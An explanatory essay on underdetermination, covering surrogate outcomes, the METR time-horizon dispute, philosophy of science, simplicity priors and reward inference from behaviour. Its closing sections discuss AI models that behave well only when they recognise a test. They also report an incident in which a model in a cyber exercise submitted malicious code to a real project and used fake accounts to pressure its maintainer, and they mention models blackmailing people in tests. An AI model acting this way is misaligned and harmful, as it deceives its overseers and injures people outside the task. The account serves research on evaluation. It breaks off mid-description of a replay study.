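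Using more surrogates makes it more plausible that the index captures the treatment's whole effect, but it does not remove hidden common causes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* offers an alternative estimator for that problem. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) also points out that people in the historical data may have received further treatments after the first. The index attributes the gains from those later treatments to the early outcomes, so it tends to exaggerate the effect of a new treatment.

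When the assumptions are doubtful, researchers can report a range. Suppose the training programme might also change lifetime earnings in ways that neither measure detects. If this hidden effect is at most $8,000 in either direction, the total effect is between $5,000 and $21,000, and the programme helps. If it could be as large as $20,000, the range is −$7,000 to $33,000, and the programme could help or harm. The short-run data are the same in both cases, so researchers need some other basis for limiting the hidden effect.

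### How well do surrogates work in practice?

Researchers can test a surrogate index by waiting for the real outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with a company's revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. The choice of surrogate mattered. A policy based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice.

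The economist David Rhys Bernard has examined the method for social programmes, where long-run results often arrive too late to guide a decision. He followed his first paper, *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, 2020), with a larger study with Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared surrogate estimates with the measured long-run effects in nine randomised trials in development economics. The surrogate estimates tended to be too low, as one would expect if programmes have benefits that the measured surrogates miss. This error is the opposite of the exaggeration caused by later investments.

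Online companies have much more experience with this problem, since the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year and can't wait months for each result. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most did not regard sign reversals as a common problem. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction.

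But Sigerson and colleagues also list reversals, several of which involve the quality of what users see:

- Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.
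- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

In the Bing experiment, users searched more because the product was failing, so a company that used searches as its surrogate would have treated the failure as an improvement.

The experts often preferred a simple surrogate to an elaborate, hard-to-explain index. For example, this week's activity can serve as a surrogate for activity in six months. They also trusted surrogates learned from past experiments more than those learned from observational data. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

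These companies know that reversals are rare because they have seen the results of many similar changes. Their record gives little reassurance about a new kind of intervention whose effects will take a century to appear. Nobody has a set of comparable interventions with known results, and the long run at Netflix is only two months.

### Two growth curves with different ceilings

The start of a growth curve is a surrogate for its eventual height, and it can be a very poor one. Logistic growth is close to exponential at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling K. If it starts from 1 with growth parameter r, its size at time t is

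x(t) = eʳᵗ / (1 + (eʳᵗ − 1) / K)

The next table compares ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000 with the same r. The last column assumes that each measurement has a typical error of 10% and that we know r and the starting size.

| Exponential curve | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Gap between the two | Measurements needed at that point for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.91 | 10.00 | 0.9% | about 1,200 |
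| 100 | 91.0 | 99.9 | 8.9% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 49% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 | 90% | 1 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of 100, but when the exponential curve has reached 10, the two logistic curves still differ by less than 1%. If the exponential doubles every seven months, it takes just under two years to reach 10 and almost six years to reach 1,000. Anyone who must decide in the second year would need about 1,200 independent measurements to tell the ceilings apart. If the growth rate r is also unknown, the problem is harder, because a slightly lower r can look like an approaching ceiling.

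Later data can be used to estimate the ceiling, K, because the growth rate, r(1 − x/K), falls as the size, x, approaches it. At a size of 100, growth has slowed by 10% if the ceiling is 1,000 and by 0.1% if it is 100,000. The data therefore provide little information about the ceiling until the curve has covered a noticeable part of the distance to it.

Someone who knows the mechanism can find the ceiling much earlier. Suppose the curves count infections in a town of 1,000 people and a city of 100,000, and everyone in both places eventually catches the disease. The first ten cases look alike, but a census gives the ceiling on the first day. This works only if the mechanism stays the same. If infected people travel from the town to the city, the town's population is no longer the limit.

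### Is measured AI progress levelling off?

A 2026 dispute about AI centred on the same problem. The research organisation METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the system succeeds 50% of the time. METR (2026) reported that in its original data the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, February 2026) fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to METR's data and put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the fit implied that AI systems had little room left to improve. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so comparing errors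 in the horizons themselves favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that the data alone generally cannot rule out either shape.

They therefore proposed a model in which an AI system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. Growth can look exponential for a while because the second curve rises as the first flattens, but this growth ends unless there is another breakthrough. The model's forecasts were similar to those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then diverged.

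An online reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar view of the data, finding that four curves fit it about equally well. The average date for reaching tasks that would take a person 125 years was July 2032 under the exponential curve and December 2029 under an accelerating one. A curve that levels off almost never reached such tasks.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that the next AI model released after the February paper had already broken the paper's curve. The essay accepts that all exponential growth eventually ends, but points out that forecasters of solar power kept predicting a slowdown that did not come. It argues that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the mechanism behind it. For people who lack that understanding, it suggests assuming that the trend will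 last about as long again as it already has. Applied to AI progress since 2019, this rule gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Because the data fit an early or a late end equally well, that figure comes almost entirely from the rule, which is a prior.

Ge and colleagues' argument later appeared as a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML under a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. But July 2026 has passed, and measured progress has not levelled off. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities have become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The new results count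 against a ceiling near the 2025 level, but they can't rule out one far above today's.

Other reanalyses support the trend but raise doubts about the scale. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did not dispute the exponential growth but found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

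The current disagreement is largely about whether the time horizon is a good surrogate for useful work. METR's tasks have mostly been ones a computer can check. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to infer the benchmark figures from a different index of AI capability, and because some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. Even so, growth can be exponential on the benchmark and much slower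 in everyday research work.

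## Can simplicity or new kinds of evidence break the tie?

When the data fit two hypotheses equally well, people usually look for a new kind of observation or prefer the simpler hypothesis. New observations have settled some famous scientific disputes, but there are questions that no observation could settle. Simplicity gives an answer more often, but if the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, no amount of data can correct a wrong answer.

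### A tie that a new instrument broke

In the early nineteenth century, some physicists thought that light was a stream of particles and others that it was a wave. Both theories explained why a ray bends when it enters water. But given how sharply it bends, the particle theory implied that light travels about 33% faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied that it travels about 25% slower. Nobody could measure the difference until 1850, when Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds and found that light was slower in water.

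Sometimes researchers find the new evidence in an unexpected place. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, gives an example from the theory of heat. If heat is the motion of molecules, water in a kettle on a fire has a minuscule chance of freezing, which a theory of heat without molecules rules out. Nobody will ever see that happen, but physicists found evidence of molecular motion elsewhere, such as in the jittering of tiny grains suspended in water. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes a tie between theories of gravity that the classic tests could not break but modern ones conceivably can.

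### Duhem and Quine on failed predictions

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, denied that Foucault had refuted the particle hypothesis of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his argument at length. Duhem held that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. The prediction about water followed from the particle hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as how particles behave inside water. Foucault's result showed that at least one of these was wrong, but not which. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that fitted the result if they had cared to.

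Astronomers faced the same choice when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

Bayes' rule can divide the blame for a failed prediction. Suppose an astronomer was 90% sure of Newton's theory and, independently, 60% sure that there was no eighth planet. Suppose also that the observed orbit of Uranus was impossible if both beliefs were true, and equally probable in the other three cases. The astronomer should then be 78% sure of Newton's theory and 13% sure that there is no eighth planet. But this division depends on the priors, so an astronomer with different priors might mainly blame the other belief.

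Duhem also argued that refuting one theory does not prove its rival, because a third may be true. He pointed out that light might be neither particles nor waves. In the twentieth century, physicists replaced both theories with a quantum theory of light.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all beliefs, including mathematics and logic. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none there can give up that belief. They could also decide that they are on the wrong street, have forgotten what brick looks like, or are hallucinating. Quine thought people choose the revision that keeps their beliefs simple and disturbs them least. He called these considerations pragmatic, but he did not think there was a deeper standard of evidence behind them.

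The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown only that people can keep any belief they like, not that doing so would be reasonable. Quine's defenders reply that standards of reasonableness are also beliefs, and so are open to revision. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same data from theories that share every observable consequence. Duhem's method always produces a rival that fits the existing data, but the evidence need not support the rival as well as it supports the original theory.

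### Van Fraassen, and Laudan and Leplin's replies

Bas van Fraassen gave an example of two theories that share every observable consequence. In Newton's physics, the universe as a whole might be at rest or moving at any constant velocity, and nobody inside it could tell. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, so someone can make full use of a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. According to the encyclopedia, he should not be read as deriving this view from the existence of equivalent theories. But the view does make such theories harmless, since if one is right about everything observable, so are the others.

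Critics replied that if we shouldn't believe whatever the evidence leaves open, we shouldn't believe a theory's predictions about the future either. Van Fraassen accepts that believing these predictions is a risk, but considers it the smallest risk that lets us make full use of the theory. His advice doesn't help Ruth and Karl with their far-future intervention, because H-plus and H-minus disagree about events that people will be able to observe, though only long after the decision.

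Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made two replies to arguments from equivalence in 1991. One was that equivalence is provisional, because new instruments change what is observable, and the other assumptions that theories need to yield predictions change too. Defenders of underdetermination answer that a theory may still have some equivalent rival at any given time, even if it isn't always the same one. A provisional tie is also a problem for someone who has to decide before it is broken.

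Their other reply was that evidence can support a theory that does not entail it. Suppose someone films the reporter from Ruth and Karl's game leaving out tails at a different game. Neither the hypothesis that the coin has two heads nor the hypothesis that he reported selectively in their game entails this discovery. But if the discovery is four times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, Ruth's odds go from 2 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin to 2 to 1 against it.

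This is good practical advice, and it shows that theories which entail the same observations need not be equally well supported. But it does not break a tie between hypotheses that agree on the probability of every possible observation. The film helps because it is more probable under one hypothesis than the other, so the two hypotheses were equivalent only with respect to the reports from one game.

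### Are the rivals different theories?

Norton suspects that the standard examples of equivalent theories are often the same theory in different words. Proving that two theories have the same observable consequences requires describing those consequences, and usually the only practical way is to use each theory's own concepts. A proof short enough for a journal article is therefore likely to work by translating one theory's concepts into the other's. If something in one theory has no counterpart in the other, it is unnecessary for the predictions and may not represent anything real.

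His best example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity predict the same result for every experiment, but Lorentz's includes a state of absolute rest that nobody can detect. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) recounts that Lorentz believed in this state until his death in 1928. Other physicists dropped the idea because the theory was simpler and explained more without it, and no practical decision depends on who was right.

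Norton concedes that nobody has to accept his diagnosis, since the theories are logically distinct. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) presents rivals to which his diagnosis does not apply. For example, photons have no mass in one theory and a tiny mass in another. The theories' predictions differ slightly, so they cannot be two wordings of one theory, but if the mass is small enough, there is no realistic prospect of telling them apart.

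Norton argues that fossils support an ancient Earth over a world created in 4004 BC with the fossils already in place, and that nothing about them points to 4004 BC instead of 8008 BC. But an ancient Earth and a 4004 BC creation both imply the fossils, so by Bayes' rule the fossils cannot change the odds between them. The 4004 BC hypothesis is improbable because of its low prior, since the prior probability of a recent creation must be divided among countless equally arbitrary dates.

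Norton's suspicion does not apply to hypotheses that are equivalent only up to a date. H-plus and H-minus imply different futures, so they are clearly different theories.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, agrees that examples like the moving universe don't show that most theories have equivalent rivals. He worries more about rivals that nobody has thought of yet. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, but in each case people accepted the earlier theory before anyone had thought of the later one. Stanford argues that this pattern recurs in nearly every field, and that scientists today are therefore probably missing alternatives too.

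Further evidence may break each of these ties, but new ties keep replacing them. Stanford calls his argument an induction from history and admits that it is fallible. Many philosophers prefer Philip Kitcher's answer, which is not to lose any confidence in a theory until someone produces an actual rival. That is reasonable for a theory scientists can go on testing, but riskier for a one-off decision, where a consideration nobody has thought of could matter as much as the known ones. Simplicity can't help here, because people can only use it to rank hypotheses they have already thought of.

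### Green and grue emeralds

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a puzzle about hypotheses that are equivalent up to a date. A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Every emerald people have examined so far is green, so it is also grue.

"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit every observation before T equally well. But the first emerald examined after T should be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. No emerald has to change colour for the grue hypothesis to be true, because those first examined after T could have been blue all along.

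Almost everyone expects green. Goodman's explanation was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in many more successful predictions. This describes people's habits of prediction well, but it gives us little evidence about emeralds. If people had used "grue" from the beginning, it would have had the same record of success before T.

Quine allowed predictions only about natural kinds, such as green things. This restriction supports a claim about emeralds after T if nature really is divided into those kinds and will stay that way. But everything people know about natural kinds also comes from before T.

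A better reason, which doesn't depend on people's vocabulary, is that emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb other colours, and nothing known about these metals depends on when somebody first looks at the stone. A sceptic can invent a grue-like version of the physics too, but Norton points out that this doubt is Hume's problem of induction. It applies to every prediction, including that bread will nourish us tomorrow, so it gives no special reason to doubt the prediction about emeralds.

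Ruth and Karl can't settle their dispute in the same way, because neither H-plus nor H-minus is a contrived hypothesis like grue, and Ruth and Karl don't have a well-tested mechanism that favours either.

### What a simplicity prior does

Simplicity seems to offer another reason to prefer green, since the definition of "grue" is longer. One way to make this exact is to measure the length L of the shortest description of each hypothesis in bits, and to halve its prior probability for every extra bit. The odds between two hypotheses are then

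posterior odds = likelihood ratio × 2^(L₂ − L₁)

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of H₁ and H₂. If H₁ is 20 bits shorter, it starts about a million to one ahead.

When the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses, twenty observations that each favour H₂ by 2 to 1 would cancel this million-to-one head start. But if the hypotheses are equivalent, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at a million to one however much data people collect. A simplicity prior therefore matters most when the data can't correct it.

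The ranking also depends on the language. Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before T and green otherwise. Suppose Ruth's language has basic words for green and blue, so she needs 10 bits to describe the green hypothesis and 30 to describe the grue one. Karl's language has basic words for grue and bleen. He has to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before T, and bleen otherwise", so for him the lengths are reversed. Ruth gives odds of a million to one for green, and Karl gives the same odds for grue. Seeing thousands of emeralds before T doesn't change either person's odds.

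Computer scientists have a partial answer, which is that the lengths of a hypothesis's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. If evidence keeps favouring one hypothesis, it will eventually outweigh this difference, and the choice of language will stop mattering. But evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis, so the choice of language can still matter however much of it accumulates. The same difficulty affects attempts to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour.

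### When does simplicity track the truth?

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that no single justification for simplicity works everywhere, but he defends its use in two kinds of case. In one, the simpler hypothesis makes the data more probable. Suppose two students give the same ten wrong answers in an exam with three wrong options per question. If they guessed independently, the chance that all ten wrong answers match is 1 in 59,049. If one copied from the other, the chance is close to 1. Copying is the simpler explanation because it needs only one source for the answers, but it is convincing because of the likelihood ratio.

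The other case is prediction, where a model with many adjustable numbers can fit the random variation in one sample and then predict badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed scoring a model by the logarithm of its likelihood minus the number of adjustable numbers. Under certain conditions, this score estimates how well the model will predict new data from the same source.

The words "from the same source" matter. An exponential curve has one fewer adjustable number than a growth curve with a ceiling, so Akaike's score usually favours it until the slowdown shows in the data. The exponential is a good choice for forecasting next month, but it is false as a claim about the distant future because nothing can grow exponentially forever.

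Neither defence helps with a true tie. If two hypotheses give the same probability to all the data that people can collect, the simpler one cannot have a higher likelihood or predict those data better. Someone can still prefer it because they believe the world is simple, or because simple theories have done well in the past, but those successes came in cases where evidence could eventually show that a theory was wrong.

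### Space-times that no observer can tell apart

Cosmology has a tie that no instrument can break, as a mathematical theorem shows. Nothing travels faster than light, so people can receive information only from events in their past light cone, the region from which light or something slower could have reached them. Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, compares an observer to an ant that can survey only 10,000 square feet of a sheet of paper, and so can't tell whether the sheet is flat and endless or rolled into a cylinder a mile around.

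Malament's *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times* (1977) gives a simple example with one dimension of space. In it, space expands so fast that even an immortal observer never sees a region wider than 2π units. If we cut out a strip of that width and join its edges, we get a second universe whose space is a closed loop. Nobody in either universe could ever find out which one they live in.

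Malament defined a space-time M as weakly observationally indistinguishable from another, M′, if for every event in M there is an event in M′ whose observable past has the same geometry. He conjectured that almost every space-time has such a counterpart. Manchak (2009) proved this in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* and showed that M′ can also satisfy every local condition that M does, including Einstein's equations. Assuming that the same laws hold everywhere therefore doesn't help to tell the two apart. The only exceptions are universes in which someone could observe all of space-time from a single event, which would require a kind of time travel.

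Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, sketches the proof:

1. Choose an endless list of events in M whose observable pasts together cover all of M.
2. Make infinitely many copies of M and reserve every other copy for one event on the list.
3. In each reserved copy, find a region outside that event's observable past. There must be one, because no event has the whole of M in its past.
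4. Cut slits there and in the neighbouring copies, and join their edges so that anything entering one slit comes out of another. These wormholes link all the copies into a chain, M′.

Every observable past in M lies inside the past of some event on the list, and the cuts leave that past intact in one of the copies. So whatever an observer in M sees, someone in the chain sees too. The reverse is not true, because someone in the chain may find a wormhole and learn that they do not live in M.

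Norton wrote in 2003 that the combined observations of all observers would determine the space-time, though nobody could ever gather them in one place. Manchak says that even the complete collection would not be enough, since each record in it has a match in the chain. They seem to be imagining different collections. If the records also showed how the observers' regions overlap, someone could fit the regions together and recover M.

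*Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (Linford, 2026) applies these results to whether the universe had a beginning. A beginning requires, among other things, a direction of time on which all observers agree. Manchak proved in 2016 that every space-time with such a direction is indistinguishable from some space-time without one. Linford concludes that we can't know whether all of physical reality began with the Big Bang.

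One objection is that nobody should take the chain seriously. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) notes that the chain contains infinitely many holes. Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, argue that a space-time can satisfy all the local conditions without being physically reasonable, and propose a further condition that Manchak's examples fail. Linford agrees that the chain is implausible, but replies that it is only one of a great many counterparts, so the chance that one of them is real may not be small even if each is improbable. For common models of an expanding universe, he also constructs counterparts that satisfy Einstein's equations and other standard physical requirements.

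Cosmologists could instead assume the cosmological principle, which says that the universe is much the same everywhere and in every direction. *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) considers whether this would narrow the possibilities enough. Linford objects that the principle is itself a claim about the whole of space-time. The principle has also lost support among cosmologists. According to the theory of inflation, the visible universe looks uniform because it grew from one tiny region, and the rest of the universe could be very different.

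Norton thinks we can reasonably infer that there are no unseen wormholes, but he can't find a principle that justifies the inference. He imagines a universe that repeats the same region 27 times, with the copies too far apart for anyone to see two of them. Simplicity favours a universe with no copies. But physicists have appealed to a principle of plenitude, the idea that nature makes as much as it can, to justify assuming that space-time has no missing pieces. That principle favours the universe with 27 copies. A prior probability would express either preference as a number, but Norton points out that the number would be no better justified than the principle behind it.

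## Can behaviour show what an AI system is aiming at?

Different aims can produce the same behaviour, so an observer who can predict everything an agent does may still not know what it is aiming at. The difference matters once the agent meets a situation where those aims lead to different actions. AI developers face this problem when they want to know whether good results in safety tests show that a system has the aims they intended.

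### Many rewards fit the same conduct

Computer scientists often represent an aim as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000, in one of the first papers on the method, that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose Ruth takes tea every morning, though she could have coffee. Perhaps tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, or tea is worth 10 and coffee 9. Even a reward of 0 for both fits, because she would then lose nothing by always taking tea.

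All these explanations assume that Ruth picks whatever is best by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

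They prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So without an assumption about the planner, the identified set for Ruth's reward function contains every reward function.

The simplest case needs only a minus sign. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

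(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An agent that maximises a reward function R acts exactly like one that minimises −R. Suppose Ruth always chooses tea over coffee. She may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and always take the best drink, or value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and always take the worst. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because the two explanations predict the same choices in all of them. But a robot designed to please her should serve tea if the first explanation is true and coffee if the second is.

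A mistake of this kind can be serious. Suppose each drink is worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to Ruth. Serving the wrong one could leave her 2 worse off than serving the right one, and a robot that chose by tossing a coin could still leave her 1 worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which is that whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

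### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these perverse explanations are among the simplest available, if we measure a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, so we cannot dismiss them as needlessly complicated. The negated pair adds little more than two minus signs to the original pair's program. Another simple pair combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, Ruth never makes a mistake, so even burning the toast counts as what she wanted.

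Any pair that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The burnt-toast pair adds only a few instructions to that minimum. The true pair probably adds much more, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are errors and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and nobody has a short formula that explains why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

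This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. The argument is also weaker for the negated pair than for the burnt-toast pair. If the minus signs add 10 bits to the description, a simplicity prior favours the true pair over its negative by about 1,000 to 1. But if the true pair needs 100 bits more than the burnt-toast pair, the same prior favours the burnt-toast pair by about 10³⁰ to 1, and no observation of Ruth will change those odds.

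### What an assumption about rationality adds

Many researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. For two drinks, a common formula is

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more tea is worth than coffee, and β is how reliably Ruth chooses the better drink. Suppose that in the long run she takes tea on 88% of mornings. Then βd is about 2. If β is 1, tea is worth 2 more than coffee, and if β is 4, it is worth 0.5 more. If β is −1, so that Ruth tends to choose the worse drink, tea is worth 2 less. The data identify only the product. Assuming that β is positive gives the sign of the preference, and assuming an exact value for β gives its size.

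The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If Ruth prefers coffee but drinks tea because the teapot is nearer, an observer using the formula will conclude that she prefers tea, and watching her on more mornings will only make the observer more confident.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation alone. They suggest that people share assumptions of this kind, since people judge one another's preferences every day and often agree. But this agreement has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

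### Which hidden differences matter in a new environment?

Even a correct assumption about the planner leaves some ambiguity about the reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, given unlimited amounts of each. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended use.

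One harmless kind is potential shaping. Write s for the present situation, a for the action and s′ for the situation that follows. Two reward functions may then be related by

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives any number to each situation, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight on rewards one step later. It is as if a robot received a bonus for entering each room and paid it back on leaving. Over a whole history the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same whatever the robot does. Its best course of action is therefore the same under both reward functions, in every environment.

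Another kind is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose that pressing a button leads to result A or result B with equal probability, and that not pressing it is worth 0. Two reward functions fit everything the robot has seen:

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average if A and B are equally likely | Average if A happens 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
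| Uneven | −2 | 10 | 4 | −0.8 |

In the original environment, where A and B are equally likely, both reward functions imply that the robot should press the button. In a new environment where A happens 90% of the time, the uneven reward function implies that it should not. A reward function that averages 4 in the original environment could have any average in the new one. For example, rewards of −126 for A and 134 for B also average 4 in the original environment, but they average −100 in the new one.

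Skalse and colleagues prove this for any data that depend only on the average value of each action, including expert demonstrations. Wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, such data put no limit on that action's average reward. The theorem requires rewards that depend on what happens after the action, and the ambiguity disappears if they depend only on the situation and the action.

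Different data can also remove the ambiguity. In the example, people could compare A with B directly, or watch the expert in an environment where A is more common. If people make more mistakes on close comparisons, their error rate shows how much better one result is than the other, which perfect judges' choices would not reveal. This works only if the errors follow the formula that researchers assume, and real people's errors are unlikely to follow it exactly.

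### Two explanations of a clean test record

Safety training raises the same problem. An AI model that behaves well in every test its developers run may have acquired the aims they intended, or it may behave well only when it expects somebody to check. If the model recognises every test, good results are equally likely under both hypotheses. The hypotheses then differ only in what they predict when the model expects no check.

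A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of the intended aims if the model often recognises tests. In the next table, which uses invented figures, a model with the intended aims never misbehaves. A test-dependent model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the others.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that a test-dependent model misbehaves in a given test | Odds for the intended aims after 200 clean tests, starting from even |
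|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.4 billion to 1 |
| 90% | 2% | 57 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 to 1 |

The same 200 test results can be overwhelming evidence or no evidence at all, depending on how well the model recognises tests. As models get better at this, developers need either many more tests or more realistic ones.

One reason to take test-dependence seriously is that training can reward only the conduct that developers check, so both kinds of model receive the same reward. Testers have also been unable to rule it out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of safety research and found no instances, but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted sabotage, but UK AISI again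 could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed their behaviour.

A clean record doesn't support the hypothesis that a model is hiding its real aim, because that hypothesis fits any clean record. Support has to come from a reasonable prior or from other evidence, and much of the misconduct that researchers have found doesn't look like careful good behaviour under observation. Models have blackmailed people and attacked computer systems during tests. Anthropic notes that, in the incidents it described from cybersecurity tests of its own models, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. Gaps in training could explain such failures without any hidden aim. A model might also have no stable aim, only habits that fit some situations better than others.

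These objections are stronger against the idea that a model has a settled hidden aim than against the milder idea that recognising a test affects how it behaves. There is now direct evidence for the milder idea.

### The UK AISI incident

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos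 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether the model attacked the maintainer because of an honest mistake about them. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

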